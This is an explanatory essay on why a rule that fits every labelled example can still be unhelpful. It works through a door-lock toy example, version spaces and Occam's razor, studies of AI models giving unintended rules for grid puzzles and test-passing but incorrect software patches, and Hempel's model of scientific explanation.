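# Correct but unhelpful explanations: choosing among hypotheses that fit every example

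## Labelled examples and the many hypotheses that fit them

An explanation can be correct and still be unhelpful. A rule that gives the right answer on every known example may also include conditions, distinctions or details that have nothing to do with why the answers are right, and a person who studies the rule then learns the wrong lesson or nothing. This problem arises whenever people or machines infer rules from examples, so it is an old topic in machine learning and the psychology of reasoning. Philosophers of science have found it in derivations that are logically valid but explain nothing, and mathematicians find it in correct proofs from which readers learn very little. The standard remedy is to prefer simpler hypotheses, but people still dispute what counts as simple and whether anything justifies the preference.

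Unless the labelled examples cover every possible case, more than one rule fits all of them, and usually an enormous number do. A problem small enough to count by hand shows how this happens.

### A door with six records

For example, a log might record six visits to a door with an electronic lock. Each record gives the outcome and four yes-or-no facts: whether the person had a valid card (V), whether it was daytime (D), whether the person carried an umbrella (U) and whether they wore a red coat (R). The records list these facts in that order, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

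| Case | Valid card | Daytime | Umbrella | Red coat | Door |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1100 | yes | yes | no | no | open |
| 1101 | yes | yes | no | yes | open |
| 1001 | yes | no | no | yes | shut |
| 0110 | no | yes | yes | no | shut |
| 0011 | no | no | yes | yes | shut |
| 1010 | yes | no | yes | no | shut |

Each row is a *labelled example*, meaning a described case together with its correct answer. A *hypothesis* is a rule that gives an answer for every possible case, including unseen ones. Its *extension* is the set of all cases for which its answer is yes, which for the door means "open". Two hypotheses can be worded very differently and have the same extension. For example, the rule "open for a valid card in daytime when there is no umbrella" covers only 1100 and 1101, so it has the same extension as a list of the two recorded openings.

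A *specification* is the set of explicit conditions that an answer has to meet before anyone accepts it. For the door it is the six records; for a computer program it might be a suite of tests, and for a proof it might be a proof checker, which is software that verifies each step. A hypothesis is *consistent* when it agrees with all the labelled examples. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gives the formal version in a textbook chapter: for Mitchell (1997), in *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a hypothesis h is consistent with a set of examples if h(x) = c(x) for every example x in the set, where c is the true rule. (Logicians use the same word for freedom from contradiction, which is a different matter.)

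Four yes-or-no facts make 2⁴ = 16 possible cases. A classifier assigns "open" or "shut" to each of the 16, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 classifiers. The log fixes six of the answers and leaves the other ten free, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 classifiers fit the log perfectly.

The log has no record of case 1110, a valid card in daytime with an umbrella and no red coat. Of the 1,024 classifiers that fit the log, 512 open the door in this case and 512 keep it shut. This is because each classifier that opens the door at 1110 can be paired with one that keeps it shut there and matches it in every other case. Since the log doesn't include 1110, if one member of the pair fits, so does the other. The same argument applies to each of the ten unseen cases. Adding a record of a seventh case would cut the 1,024 classifiers to 512, but those would still split evenly on each of the nine cases left unseen. Only a log of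 all 16 cases would settle the rule, and it would leave no unseen cases to predict.

Under one of the 1,024 hypotheses, the door opens only in the two recorded openings. Under another, it stays shut only in the four recorded refusals. Both fit every case in the log, but they disagree on every other case. Poole and Mackworth, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, use a similar pair of imaginary learners to argue that learning should be judged by performance on unseen examples.

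### Restricting the language

One way to reduce the number is to allow only rules of a certain form. A *literal* is an attribute or its negation, such as "umbrella" (U) or "no umbrella" (¬U). A conjunction joins literals with "and", written ∧, so V∧D is the rule "open if the card is valid and it is daytime". Each of the four attributes can be plain, negated or absent, which gives 3⁴ = 81 conjunctions. Adding the rule that never opens the door makes 82, or about one in 800 of the classifiers.

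Only three conjunctions fit the log. Both recorded openings had a valid card, daytime and no umbrella, but the red coat was present in one and absent in the other. A conjunction that covers both openings can therefore use only the literals V, D and ¬U. That leaves eight candidates, including the empty conjunction, which always opens the door. The refusal at 1001 rules out the empty conjunction, V, ¬U and V∧¬U, and the refusal at 0110 rules out D. The remaining candidates are V∧D, D∧¬U and V∧D∧¬U.

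The *version space* is the set of all hypotheses in a given language that are consistent with the examples so far. For the door, it has 1,024 members if the language allows every classifier and three if it allows only conjunctions. Listing the members one by one works for a small language but is impractical for a large one. In the late 1970s Mitchell introduced candidate elimination, which avoids the listing by using the fact that some rules are more general than others. For example, D is more general than V∧D because it opens the door in every case where V∧D does and in some others. The method stores only the most specific and the most general members of the version space and adjusts them as each example arrives.

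| Record | Most specific | Most general |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (none yet) | never open | always open |
| 1100 open | V∧D∧¬U∧¬R | always open |
| 1101 open | V∧D∧¬U | always open |
| 1001 shut | V∧D∧¬U | D |
| 0110 shut | V∧D∧¬U | V∧D and D∧¬U |
| 0011 shut | V∧D∧¬U | V∧D and D∧¬U |
| 1010 shut | V∧D∧¬U | V∧D and D∧¬U |

An opening can loosen the most specific rule, and a refusal can tighten the most general ones. After 1100, the most specific rule describes that visit in full, and 1101 then removes the condition on the coat. The most general rule, "always open", is wrong about 1001. The smallest repairs would be to require ¬V, D, U or ¬R, but only D agrees with both recorded openings. D is also wrong about 0110, so the method repairs it by adding either V or ¬U, which leaves two most general rules.

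The two ends are enough to identify every rule that fits the examples. A rule at least as general as the specific end covers every recorded opening, and a rule at least as specific as some member of the general end covers no recorded refusal. Any rule that meets both conditions therefore fits, and by a theorem Mitchell states, no other rule does. For the door, no rule lies between the ends, so they are the whole version space. Mitchell's own example concerns the days on which Aldo enjoys his water sport. Six weather attributes give 96 possible days and 973 distinct conjunctions. After four labelled days, six conjunctions still fit, and the method has to store three of them.

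Whether an example is informative depends on which hypotheses the learner considers from the start. The last two rows of the door's table rule out no further hypotheses for a learner that considers only conjunctions, but each row halves the number of classifiers that fit when any classifier is allowed.

### Two short rules that tie

V∧D and D∧¬U have two literals each and fit all six records, but they give different answers in four unseen cases. When someone has a valid card and an umbrella in daytime (1110 and 1111, without and with the red coat), only V∧D opens the door. When someone has neither in daytime (0100 and 0101), only D∧¬U opens it. A lock that followed D∧¬U would therefore admit anyone without an umbrella during the day, whether or not they had a valid card.

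Anyone who knows what a card reader is for will guess that V∧D is the *intended rule*, the rule that the person who supplied the examples had in mind. That guess draws on knowledge about doors that the log doesn't contain. In the three daytime records, the people with valid cards had no umbrella and the person without a valid card had one. "Valid card" and "no umbrella" therefore have the same values in those records, and studying the log's six rows can't tell us which one the rule depends on.

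Two more visits would be enough to identify the rule if the learner could choose them. If the door opens at 1110, only V∧D still fits. If it stays shut, a visit at 0100 distinguishes D∧¬U from V∧D∧¬U. Mitchell points out that the best query is one that half the hypotheses in the version space classify as positive. In favourable cases, the number of queries needed is then the base-2 logarithm of the version space's size, rounded up, which is two for three hypotheses.

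A learner who has only the log could instead let the three surviving conjunctions vote. In each of the four disputed cases, two of the three predict that the door stays shut, so the majority answer is always "shut" and the vote reproduces V∧D∧¬U. This is the longest of the three rules, and it predicts an opening in exactly the cases where the log records one. The majority answer is the most probable one if all the hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, but nothing in the log supports that assumption.

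Ties of this kind also occur outside toy examples. *ArborEnum* (2026) cites an estimate that 20 yes-or-no attributes allow about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ decision trees of depth four. A decision tree is a flow chart of questions, and its depth limits how many questions any one case has to pass. The number of unrestricted classifiers over the same attributes is far larger, with more than 300,000 digits. Real data also contain errors, and one wrong label is enough to make candidate elimination discard the true rule. Researchers therefore often study a looser relative of the version space, the "Rashomon set" of all models whose score comes within some tolerance of the best. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, note that standard machine-learning pipelines often admit many such near-optimal models. Some of these models are the same rule written differently. *Leveraging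 Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) compared the near-optimal trees for four datasets and found that a substantial number shared identical decision logic. The remaining trees differ in logic, and their nearly equal scores give little reason to pick one over another.

### Why fit is not enough

Mitchell drew the general conclusion in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. By "bias" he meant "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than strict consistency with the examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins, 1995, *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*). The argument is the pairing argument from the door example, applied to any set of cases. If a learner admits every classifier and asks only for fit, the classifiers that fit split evenly on each unseen case, so the examples alone give the learner no grounds for any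 prediction. This claim is narrower than the no-free-lunch theorem, which compares whole methods of prediction.

Mitchell's later chapter defines a learner's inductive bias precisely, as a minimal set of assumptions that, together with the examples and the description of a new case, would let someone *deduce* the learner's answer. The unseen case 1000 is a valid card at night with neither umbrella nor red coat, and all three surviving conjunctions keep the door shut. If the true rule is a conjunction of literals, it must be one of those three, so the door must stay shut. Without that assumption, the rules that fit the examples are again evenly split, with 512 opening the door and 512 keeping it shut.

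Mitchell also ranks learners by the strength of their bias, and the door example illustrates the ranking. A rote learner, which only looks up stored records, assumes nothing and answers none of the ten unseen cases. Candidate elimination assumes that the true rule is a conjunction, and it answers six if it responds only when every hypothesis in the version space gives the same answer. A method that Mitchell calls Find-S keeps only the most specific conjunction that fits the examples and treats every case outside it as a refusal. It answers "shut" for all ten, and two of those answers are wrong if the intended rule is V∧D.

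Poole and Mackworth's *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* calls confining the search to conjunctions a restriction bias. Under this bias, one more record can leave no hypothesis that fits. Suppose a seventh record showed the door opening at 1000. The three openings would then share only V and ¬U, but V∧¬U also opens the door at 1001, where it stayed shut. No conjunction would fit all seven records, though 512 unrestricted classifiers would, and it would be unclear whether the true rule was not a conjunction or the log contained a mistake. A preference bias avoids this by admitting every classifier and ranking them. Decision-tree learning works this way, since trees can express any yes-or-no rule and the learner ranks small trees higher.

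The usual candidate for the ranking is *Occam's razor*, the advice to prefer the simpler of two hypotheses when other things are equal. Poole and Mackworth, in *Limitations*, describe choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits the data as the most common bias. The principle is named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, though its modern form is only loosely connected to him. Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, gives Ockham's own wording as "plurality should not be posited without necessity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* separates two readings: that it is rational to *believe* the simpler theory, and that it is rational to *adopt* it as a working theory. These readings need different defences, and Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, notes that a justification for the principle has been elusive in both philosophy and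 machine learning. In the door example, if simplicity is measured by the number of literals, the razor rules out V∧D∧¬U but leaves V∧D and D∧¬U tied at two literals each, even though they disagree about four visitors.

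## How a correct hypothesis can contain irrelevant structure

Suppose the intended rule for the door is V∧D, so it opens for a valid card in daytime. V∧D∧¬U, which adds a no-umbrella condition, also fits the six records. So does (V∧D∧R)∨(V∧D∧¬R), where ∨ means "or". Under this rule, the door opens for a valid card in daytime, either with a red coat or without one. Both of these longer rules contain *irrelevant structure*, meaning parts that play no role in what makes the answers correct. The umbrella condition gives wrong answers in two unseen cases, while the coat conditions never change an answer, and this difference affects how someone could discover them.

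### When another example can help

V∧D∧¬U and V∧D differ on cases 1110 and 1111, the daytime visits with a valid card and an umbrella, so a record of either case would eliminate one of them. Any two hypotheses with different extensions differ on at least one case, and a record of that case would likewise eliminate one of them.

How soon this happens depends on who visits. If all 16 cases were equally likely, each visit would have a 1/8 chance of being one of the two disputed cases, and the chance that none of the next ten visits was one of them would be (7/8)¹⁰, or about 26%. But suppose everyone with a valid card parks in a garage under the building and never carries an umbrella. Then the disputed cases don't occur, and the umbrella condition could stay in the rule for years, until the garage closes.

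No visit can distinguish the coat rule from V∧D. Everyone either wears a red coat or doesn't, so both rules open the door in the same four cases (1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111). Any log that fits one rule therefore fits the other, even if it covers all 16 cases. Finding the redundancy requires examining the rule itself. For the door, that means comparing 16 answers. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, it means comparing about a million, which is easy for a computer, but no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs always behave alike.

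Software testing has the same limits. *Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) compares systems that repair faulty programs. It gives candidate repairs the same label, correct or incorrect, if their code is identical apart from comments and spacing. Comments can make a program much easier or harder to understand, but they don't affect its test results. The paper also repeats the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's observation that a test can show that a program is wrong but never that it is right.

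### Four forms

An *idle condition* and a *needless case split* both add structure to a rule without changing its extension. An idle condition always holds when the rest of the rule does. In V∧D∧(V∨R), the last part requires a valid card or a red coat, and anyone with a valid card has already met it. A needless case split divides the cases into groups and then treats the groups alike, as the coat rule does.

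A *coincidental feature* matches the correct answers in the records but has no connection with them elsewhere. "No umbrella" is an example, because both people who got in happened not to have one. A hypothesis can add a coincidental feature to the intended conditions, as in V∧D∧¬U, or substitute it for one of them, as in D∧¬U, which ignores the card.

A *memorised list* stores individual cases instead of a general condition. The list "open for 1100 and 1101, otherwise shut" fits the log but is wrong about 1110 and 1111. Adding those two cases would make the list agree with V∧D in every case, so no further example could show it to be wrong. The complete list for the door has only four entries. With 20 attributes, a list equivalent to a rule that requires two of them would need 2¹⁸ = 262,144 entries, and a person could check many of them without noticing that only two attributes matter.

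| Form | Rule for the door | Wrong answers if V∧D is intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idle condition | V∧D∧(V∨R) | none |
| Needless case split | (V∧D∧R)∨(V∧D∧¬R) | none |
| Coincidental feature, added | V∧D∧¬U | 1110, 1111 |
| Coincidental feature, as a replacement | D∧¬U | 0100, 0101, 1110, 1111 |
| Memorised list, incomplete | 1100 or 1101 | 1110, 1111 |
| Memorised list, complete | 1100, 1101, 1110 or 1111 | none |

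### The deletion test

A natural definition is that a condition is irrelevant if the rule still fits the labelled examples without it. This works well for the philosophers' example of hexed salt, which dissolves in water just as ordinary salt does, but it works less well for the door.

V∧D∧¬U has three conditions to try:

- Deleting V leaves D∧¬U, which fits all six records.
- Deleting ¬U leaves V∧D, which also fits all six.
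- Deleting D leaves V∧¬U, which opens the door at 1001, where it stayed shut.

So according to the test, the valid card and the missing umbrella are both irrelevant. But deleting both leaves only D, which wrongly opens the door at 0110, so either condition can be deleted only if the other stays.

The result therefore depends on the order of deletion, even when the test, the starting rule and the log are the same. Deleting ¬U first leaves V∧D. Deleting V first leaves D∧¬U, which omits the card requirement even though the rule is for a card lock. Neither result can be shortened further, because no single literal fits the log. A fixed order, such as left to right, would make the procedure repeatable, but the result would then depend on whether the rule was written as V∧D∧¬U or as ¬U∧D∧V.

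The result also depends on what the log contains. If the log had no refusals, we could keep deleting parts of the rule until only the trivial rule that accepts everything was left. Deleting parts of the rule cannot replace a visit that separates the card from the umbrella, such as 1110.

One might try to repair the test by requiring that a deletion leave the whole extension unchanged, rather than just the answers in the log. This stricter version does find idle conditions and needless case splits. It finds nothing to delete in V∧D∧¬U, because removing any of the three literals changes some answer. It also doesn't always lead to a unique result. Consider another lock, which opens unless V, D and U are all true or all false. The following rule describes it correctly:

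(V∧¬D) ∨ (D∧¬U) ∨ (U∧¬V) ∨ (D∧¬V) ∨ (U∧¬D) ∨ (V∧¬U)

The first three clauses cover every case in which this lock opens, and so do the last three. A person can delete either half, and then every remaining clause is needed. The two shortened rules cover the same cases but share no clauses, so there is no core of necessary clauses to find with the test.

Once no more parts can be deleted, the test has shown that each remaining part is needed *given the others*. This helps tidy a rule, but it doesn't show that those parts are what make the answers correct.

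### Rules for grid puzzles

To measure how often irrelevant structure occurs, researchers need to see solvers' rules as well as their answers. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, collected both for a set of puzzles called ConceptARC. These are similar to, but simpler than, the puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a well-known test for AI systems. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids (the labelled examples), works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid (the unseen case). ConceptARC has 480 tasks, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

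The researchers asked three AI models for an output grid and a rule in words: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. For comparison, they used rules that an earlier study had collected from people online. One team member put each rule into one of three classes, and a second reviewed the decision:

- *correct-intended*: the rule fits the demonstrations and uses the concept that the puzzle's designers had in mind;
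- *correct-unintended*: the rule fits the demonstrations but uses something else;
- *incorrect*: the rule doesn't fit the demonstrations.

The classification took some judgment. Four annotators independently classified a sample of 192 rules, and pairs of annotators agreed on about 85% of them on average.

In the main comparison, the models received each grid as an array of digits from 0 to 9, with each digit arbitrarily assigned to a colour. One task requires the solver to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fits all the demonstrations but gave the wrong output for the new grid. Another task requires the solver to return the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule also fits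 the demonstrations, and it gave the right output for the new grid. Both rules rely on a coincidental feature.

Other rules in the study resemble a memorised list. In a task about completing a shape, o3 linked each demonstration's output to the number of coloured cells and ignored the grey template that the solver was supposed to use. Some rules were elaborate procedures. To extract one copy of a repeated object, o3 proposed deleting the background cells, finding the shortest repeating unit in each row, trimming the rows to a common width, then repeating the search vertically. This procedure works on every demonstration, but a reader would struggle to learn from it that the task is about picking out an object. Claude identified the bottom shape in a stack as the colour with the lowest density, meaning its number of cells divided by the area of the box around them. Beger and colleagues note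 that this rule would also have worked on the task's other test grids, but not on slight variations of the puzzle.

The table gives the results when the models worked from text, used medium reasoning effort and could run Python code. The last four columns divide the correct grids by the rule that came with them.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
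| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Unintended rules, which fit every example but miss the intended pattern, accompanied 21% of o3's correct grids and 3% of people's.

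The study also classifies the rules behind o3's wrong grids, so we can estimate how often one unseen case detects an unintended rule. Based on the study's percentages, o3 gave an unintended rule in about 137 tasks and still got the grid right in about 76 of them. When it gave the intended rule, it got about 264 of 275 grids right. Unintended rules therefore led to wrong grids much more often than intended ones, but checking one new grid would miss more than half of them.

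The comparison with people is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers. The researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the human rules behind correct grids, because the rules were missing or too unclear. If all of those were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would rise from 7% to 26%, almost level with o3. That assumption is extreme, and excluding the unclassified rules gives about 9%, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points. The earlier study also collected no rules from people who got the grid wrong.

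People also saw pictures, so they had no digits to sort. Beger and colleagues accept that people given digits might take some of the same shortcuts, but nobody has tested this. When the models worked from images, o3's grid accuracy fell to 29.2%, although it stated the intended rule in 40.0% of tasks. With images, then, grid accuracy understated how often the model had found the right idea.

There is some direct evidence that the digits matter. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 puzzles from the original ARC set, changed only by replacing the digits with symbols such as "!" and "&". Accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. One possible remedy is to add examples in which the coincidence does not hold. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) treat the puzzles as images and train their model on extra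 copies with the colours swapped. A rule that depends on the order of the colour codes will usually fail on these copies.

Individual answers also varied from run to run. The researchers gave each model the same 48 test cases three times, and all three rules fell into the same class in only 54% to 56% of comparable cases. The overall percentages were stable, so the study is better evidence of how often these models gave unintended rules than of how any model approaches a particular puzzle. A stated rule also may not describe how the model reached its answer, although rule and grid matched in over 90% of the cases examined. All three models date from 2025 and much stronger ones have since appeared, so the percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for current systems.

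An unintended rule can still be correct. Beger and colleagues write that they "do not consider such rules to be incorrect" in their correct-unintended class, and describe them as a mismatch with the concepts people were meant to use. Chen, Wang and Wang (2026), who designed another set of grid puzzles, make this standard explicit in *ARCANA*. When several rules fit the examples, they choose the one "most natural to humans", with the lowest cognitive burden. The order of the colour codes is a real regularity in the data, and nothing in the demonstrations indicates that it is arbitrary. Philosophers make a related point with the invented colour word "grue". Calling the colour codes irrelevant requires knowing what the puzzle's designers meant, just as calling the umbrella irrelevant requires knowing about card readers.

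### Program patches that pass the tests

Automated program repair provides larger samples, and its failures have practical consequences. A repair system takes a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It searches for a *patch*, a change to the code that makes every test pass. The tests are the specification, and each patch is a hypothesis about how the program should behave. Researchers call a patch *plausible* if it passes the tests and *correct* if it repairs the fault.

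In the early 2010s, the developers of GenProg, one of these systems, reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 defects in real programs. Qi, Long and colleagues examined the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015) and found that GenProg had produced a correct patch for only 2 of the 105 defects.

Some of the tests checked only that the program finished without reporting an error and ignored its output. For 37 of the 55 supposed repairs, no reported patch gave the right outputs even on the test inputs. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, which did give the right outputs on those inputs, 104 were equivalent to a single change that removed functionality, such as deleting a block of code or making a function return early. Some of these patches removed features that users wanted, and some introduced security holes.

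This is the deletion test applied to software, with bad results, because the program needed code that the tests did not show to be necessary. To demonstrate the problem, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that could only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. They also reran GenProg on the defects for which it had produced incorrect patches, using repaired test scripts and extra tests that exposed those patches. This time it found no patches at all, so the better examples eliminated the bad hypotheses but did not lead the search to correct ones.

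Current systems use language models and do far better. Researchers often evaluate them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. For each one, the system receives the issue description and the project's code and writes a patch, which the benchmark checks with tests that the developers attached to their own fix.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied three systems' patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The benchmark ran only the test files that the developers had changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 7.8% of the patches failed. They then used a language model to write new tests to expose differences in behavior between each patch and the developers' fix, and found differences for 29.6% of the patches.

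A generated patch for SymPy, a mathematics library, shows how an irrelevant condition can get into a program. When the user had switched off automatic evaluation, SymPy wrongly rejected certain points in the plane because its check for imaginary coordinates gave false positives. The developers corrected the check, whereas the generated patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but users could now create points that did have imaginary coordinates. In the reported issue, evaluation being off always coincided with a false positive, much as having no umbrella coincided with having a valid card in the door's daytime records.

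A patch that behaves differently may still be correct, because the issue may not specify all of the behaviour. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of 77 patches that behaved differently and judged 28.6% of them definitely incorrect. From this they estimated that about 11% of all the test-passing patches were wrong. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of such measurements, lists the counts as 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. Because two-thirds of the sample is undecided, the 11% estimate is rough and may well be too low.

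Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a higher rate in a larger study, *SWE-ABS*. They collected 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, from the 30 leading systems on the same benchmark. They used a language model to write tests for code that the existing tests had missed, then to write subtly wrong patches that still passed and further tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the collected patches (19.8%), and the top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

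For example, one issue concerned how Django, a web framework, passes a password to a database program. The password must be text, so the developers' fix converts it first. The original test used a password that was already text, and 25 patches without the conversion passed. When Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand, they attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others.

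The 19.8% figure depends on the quality of the new tests, which can also contain irrelevant structure. A test might require the developers' exact wording for an error message and so reject a patch that solves the problem equally well. Yu and colleagues found new tests of this kind in 53 of the 500 tasks and revised or removed them before computing their main result. Excluding those 53 tasks leaves 1,683 rejected patches, about 15% of the total. OpenAI has pointed out that human-written tests from open-source projects can also be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change.

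Sometimes the recorded test result is wrong. Language models often reproduce the developers' fix exactly, and these copies should pass. In one archive of patches for Java programs, Nafis found that 10.7% of them were recorded as failing. A learner who trusted every label in that archive would reject some correct hypotheses.

Letting a system revise its patch until it passes the tests doesn't solve the problem either. Wu and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a model generated tests for 449 tasks and other tests were held back. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated tests, but 50 of these failed the held-back tests. After the model revised its patches using the generated tests, 251 passed them, but 64 of these failed the held-back tests. Revision therefore produced 22 more patches that passed the generated tests, but only 8 more that also passed the held-back tests.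 The share of passing patches that failed the held-back tests rose from 21.8% to 25.5%. With GPT-4o, it rose from 33.0% to 35.9%.

Stronger tests can catch only the patches that behave wrongly. METR (2026) also looked for other defects by asking four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark to review 296 AI-written patches as they would in their normal work. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. It adjusted this estimate for the reviewers' strictness, because they approved only 68% of a sample of human patches that the projects had already accepted. The AI systems dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to comments.

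Some of the rejected patches failed to solve the issue or broke other code, and better tests could have caught those. Maintainers objected to the code quality of others, for instance because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Like the coat rule, verbose code can give the right output for every possible input, in which case no further test will reveal the problem.

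## Valid derivations that do not explain

The records for the door and the tests for software patches check only answers. A stricter specification could also check the reasoning behind an answer. Hempel and Oppenheim proposed one for scientific explanations in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). Philosophers call it the deductive-nomological model because it requires a deduction from a law (*nomos* in Greek). From the late 1950s, critics published derivations that meet all its conditions but explain nothing.

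### The deductive-nomological model

Hempel and Oppenheim treat an explanation as an argument whose conclusion describes the fact in question. They set four conditions:

- The conclusion follows logically from the premises.
- The premises include at least one general law, and the derivation needs it.
- Experiment or observation could, at least in principle, test the premises.
- The premises are true.

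The third condition adds little, because premises that entail an observable fact are already testable.

One of Hempel and Oppenheim's examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury first drops and then rises. The glass warms first, so it expands and leaves more room inside. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass does. Both movements follow from the facts about this thermometer and the laws for the expansion of glass and mercury and the slow conduction of heat through glass. Anyone who knew these premises beforehand could have predicted the result. Hempel and Oppenheim held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ in whether we already know that the event happened.

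In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel later compared the model to logicians' formal standards for proofs. Working mathematicians skip steps, and scientists leave out laws that everyone knows. A formal standard describes what the complete version would contain, so that critics can judge whether an omission matters.

### Three derivations that meet the conditions

Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a history of the debate, collects the standard counterexamples. In one, a person in a funny hat casts a "dissolving spell" on some table salt, and the salt then dissolves in water:

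1. All hexed table salt dissolves in water.
2. This is hexed table salt, and someone put it in water.
3. Therefore it dissolved.

Both premises are true, since all table salt dissolves in water. The conclusion follows from them, and it wouldn't follow without the first. The derivation therefore meets the conditions, but the spell had nothing to do with the salt dissolving.

The second case has the same form. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to become pregnant. John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he has not become pregnant.

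In the third case, a flagpole is 10 metres tall and the sun is 30° above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow on level ground is 10 / tan 30°, or about 17.3 metres long. This calculation reasonably explains the shadow's length. But we can also start from the shadow and calculate that the pole is 17.3 × tan 30°, or about 10 metres tall. The second calculation uses the same law and equally true premises, yet nobody would say that the pole is 10 metres tall *because* its shadow is 17.3 metres long.

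The salt and pill derivations fail to explain because they include irrelevant facts. The flagpole derivation needs both the shadow's length and the sun's angle, but it doesn't explain the pole's height because the shadow is an effect of the pole. Similarly, astronomers can deduce a lunar eclipse from the positions of the sun, earth and moon a week afterwards as easily as from their positions a week before. Hempel considered requiring the stated conditions to come before the event, but Salmon reports that he decided against it.

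The model requires that the derivation need its law, but this check applies only to whole premises, so it misses a superfluous word inside the law, such as "hexed" in the salt case. The deletion test easily detects the word, because without it the law is still true and the derivation still valid. Salmon notes that several technical devices can block such cases in deductive explanations, though he considers the problem more acute for probabilistic ones. Neither the deletion test nor these devices resolve the flagpole case.

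A defender could instead deny that the statement about hexed salt is a law. Hempel distinguished laws from accidental truths, such as "every member of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 is bald." However, the hexed-salt statement has no exceptions and would hold for any other salt someone hexed, so it is much more like a law than like the statement about the board. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that rejecting it would require a principled account of laws, and that philosophers have not agreed on one.

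### Four accounts of relevance

Later philosophers tried to state what the model lacks. The table shows how four of their proposals handle the three cases.

| Account | What makes a factor relevant | Salt and pills | Pole's height from shadow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salmon | it changes the probability of the outcome | excluded | allowed |
| Kitcher | it belongs to the most economical set of derivations | excluded | excluded |
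| Woodward | changing it would change the outcome | excluded | excluded |
| Strevens | a causal derivation of the outcome needs it | excluded | excluded |

**Statistical relevance.** In 1971 Wesley Salmon proposed that, within a population A, an attribute C is relevant to an outcome B if P(B | A, C) ≠ P(B | A). To explain an individual's outcome, we divide the population into groups with different probabilities of B, until no attribute would split any group further in this way. The explanation gives the probability of B in the whole population and in each group, along with the individual's group.

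Suppose that the yearly chance of pregnancy is 0% for men, 1% for women who take the pills and 20% for women who don't. If half the population are men, and half of the women take the pills, the overall rate is about 5%. Taking the pills is relevant in the whole population, because the rate among those who take them is about 1%. But among men the rate is zero with or without pills, so the explanation for John Jones places him in the group of men and leaves out the pills. It leaves out the spell for the same reason, since salt dissolves with probability 1 whether or not anyone has hexed it. Salmon concluded that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations".

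Statistical relevance has no direction, though. For any B and C with non-zero probabilities,

P(B | C) / P(B) = P(C | B) / P(C),

because both sides equal P(B∧C) / (P(B) P(C)). If the pole's height raises the probability of a certain shadow, that shadow raises the probability of the height by the same factor.

Different causal arrangements can produce the same probabilities. A fall in air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm. Once we know the pressure, the reading does not change the probability of a storm, so Salmon's account correctly excludes the barometer from the explanation. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* notes that the same pattern would arise if the barometer's reading changed the air pressure, which then caused the storm. We know this is false because tampering with a barometer does not change the weather, but the probabilities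 do not include that fact.

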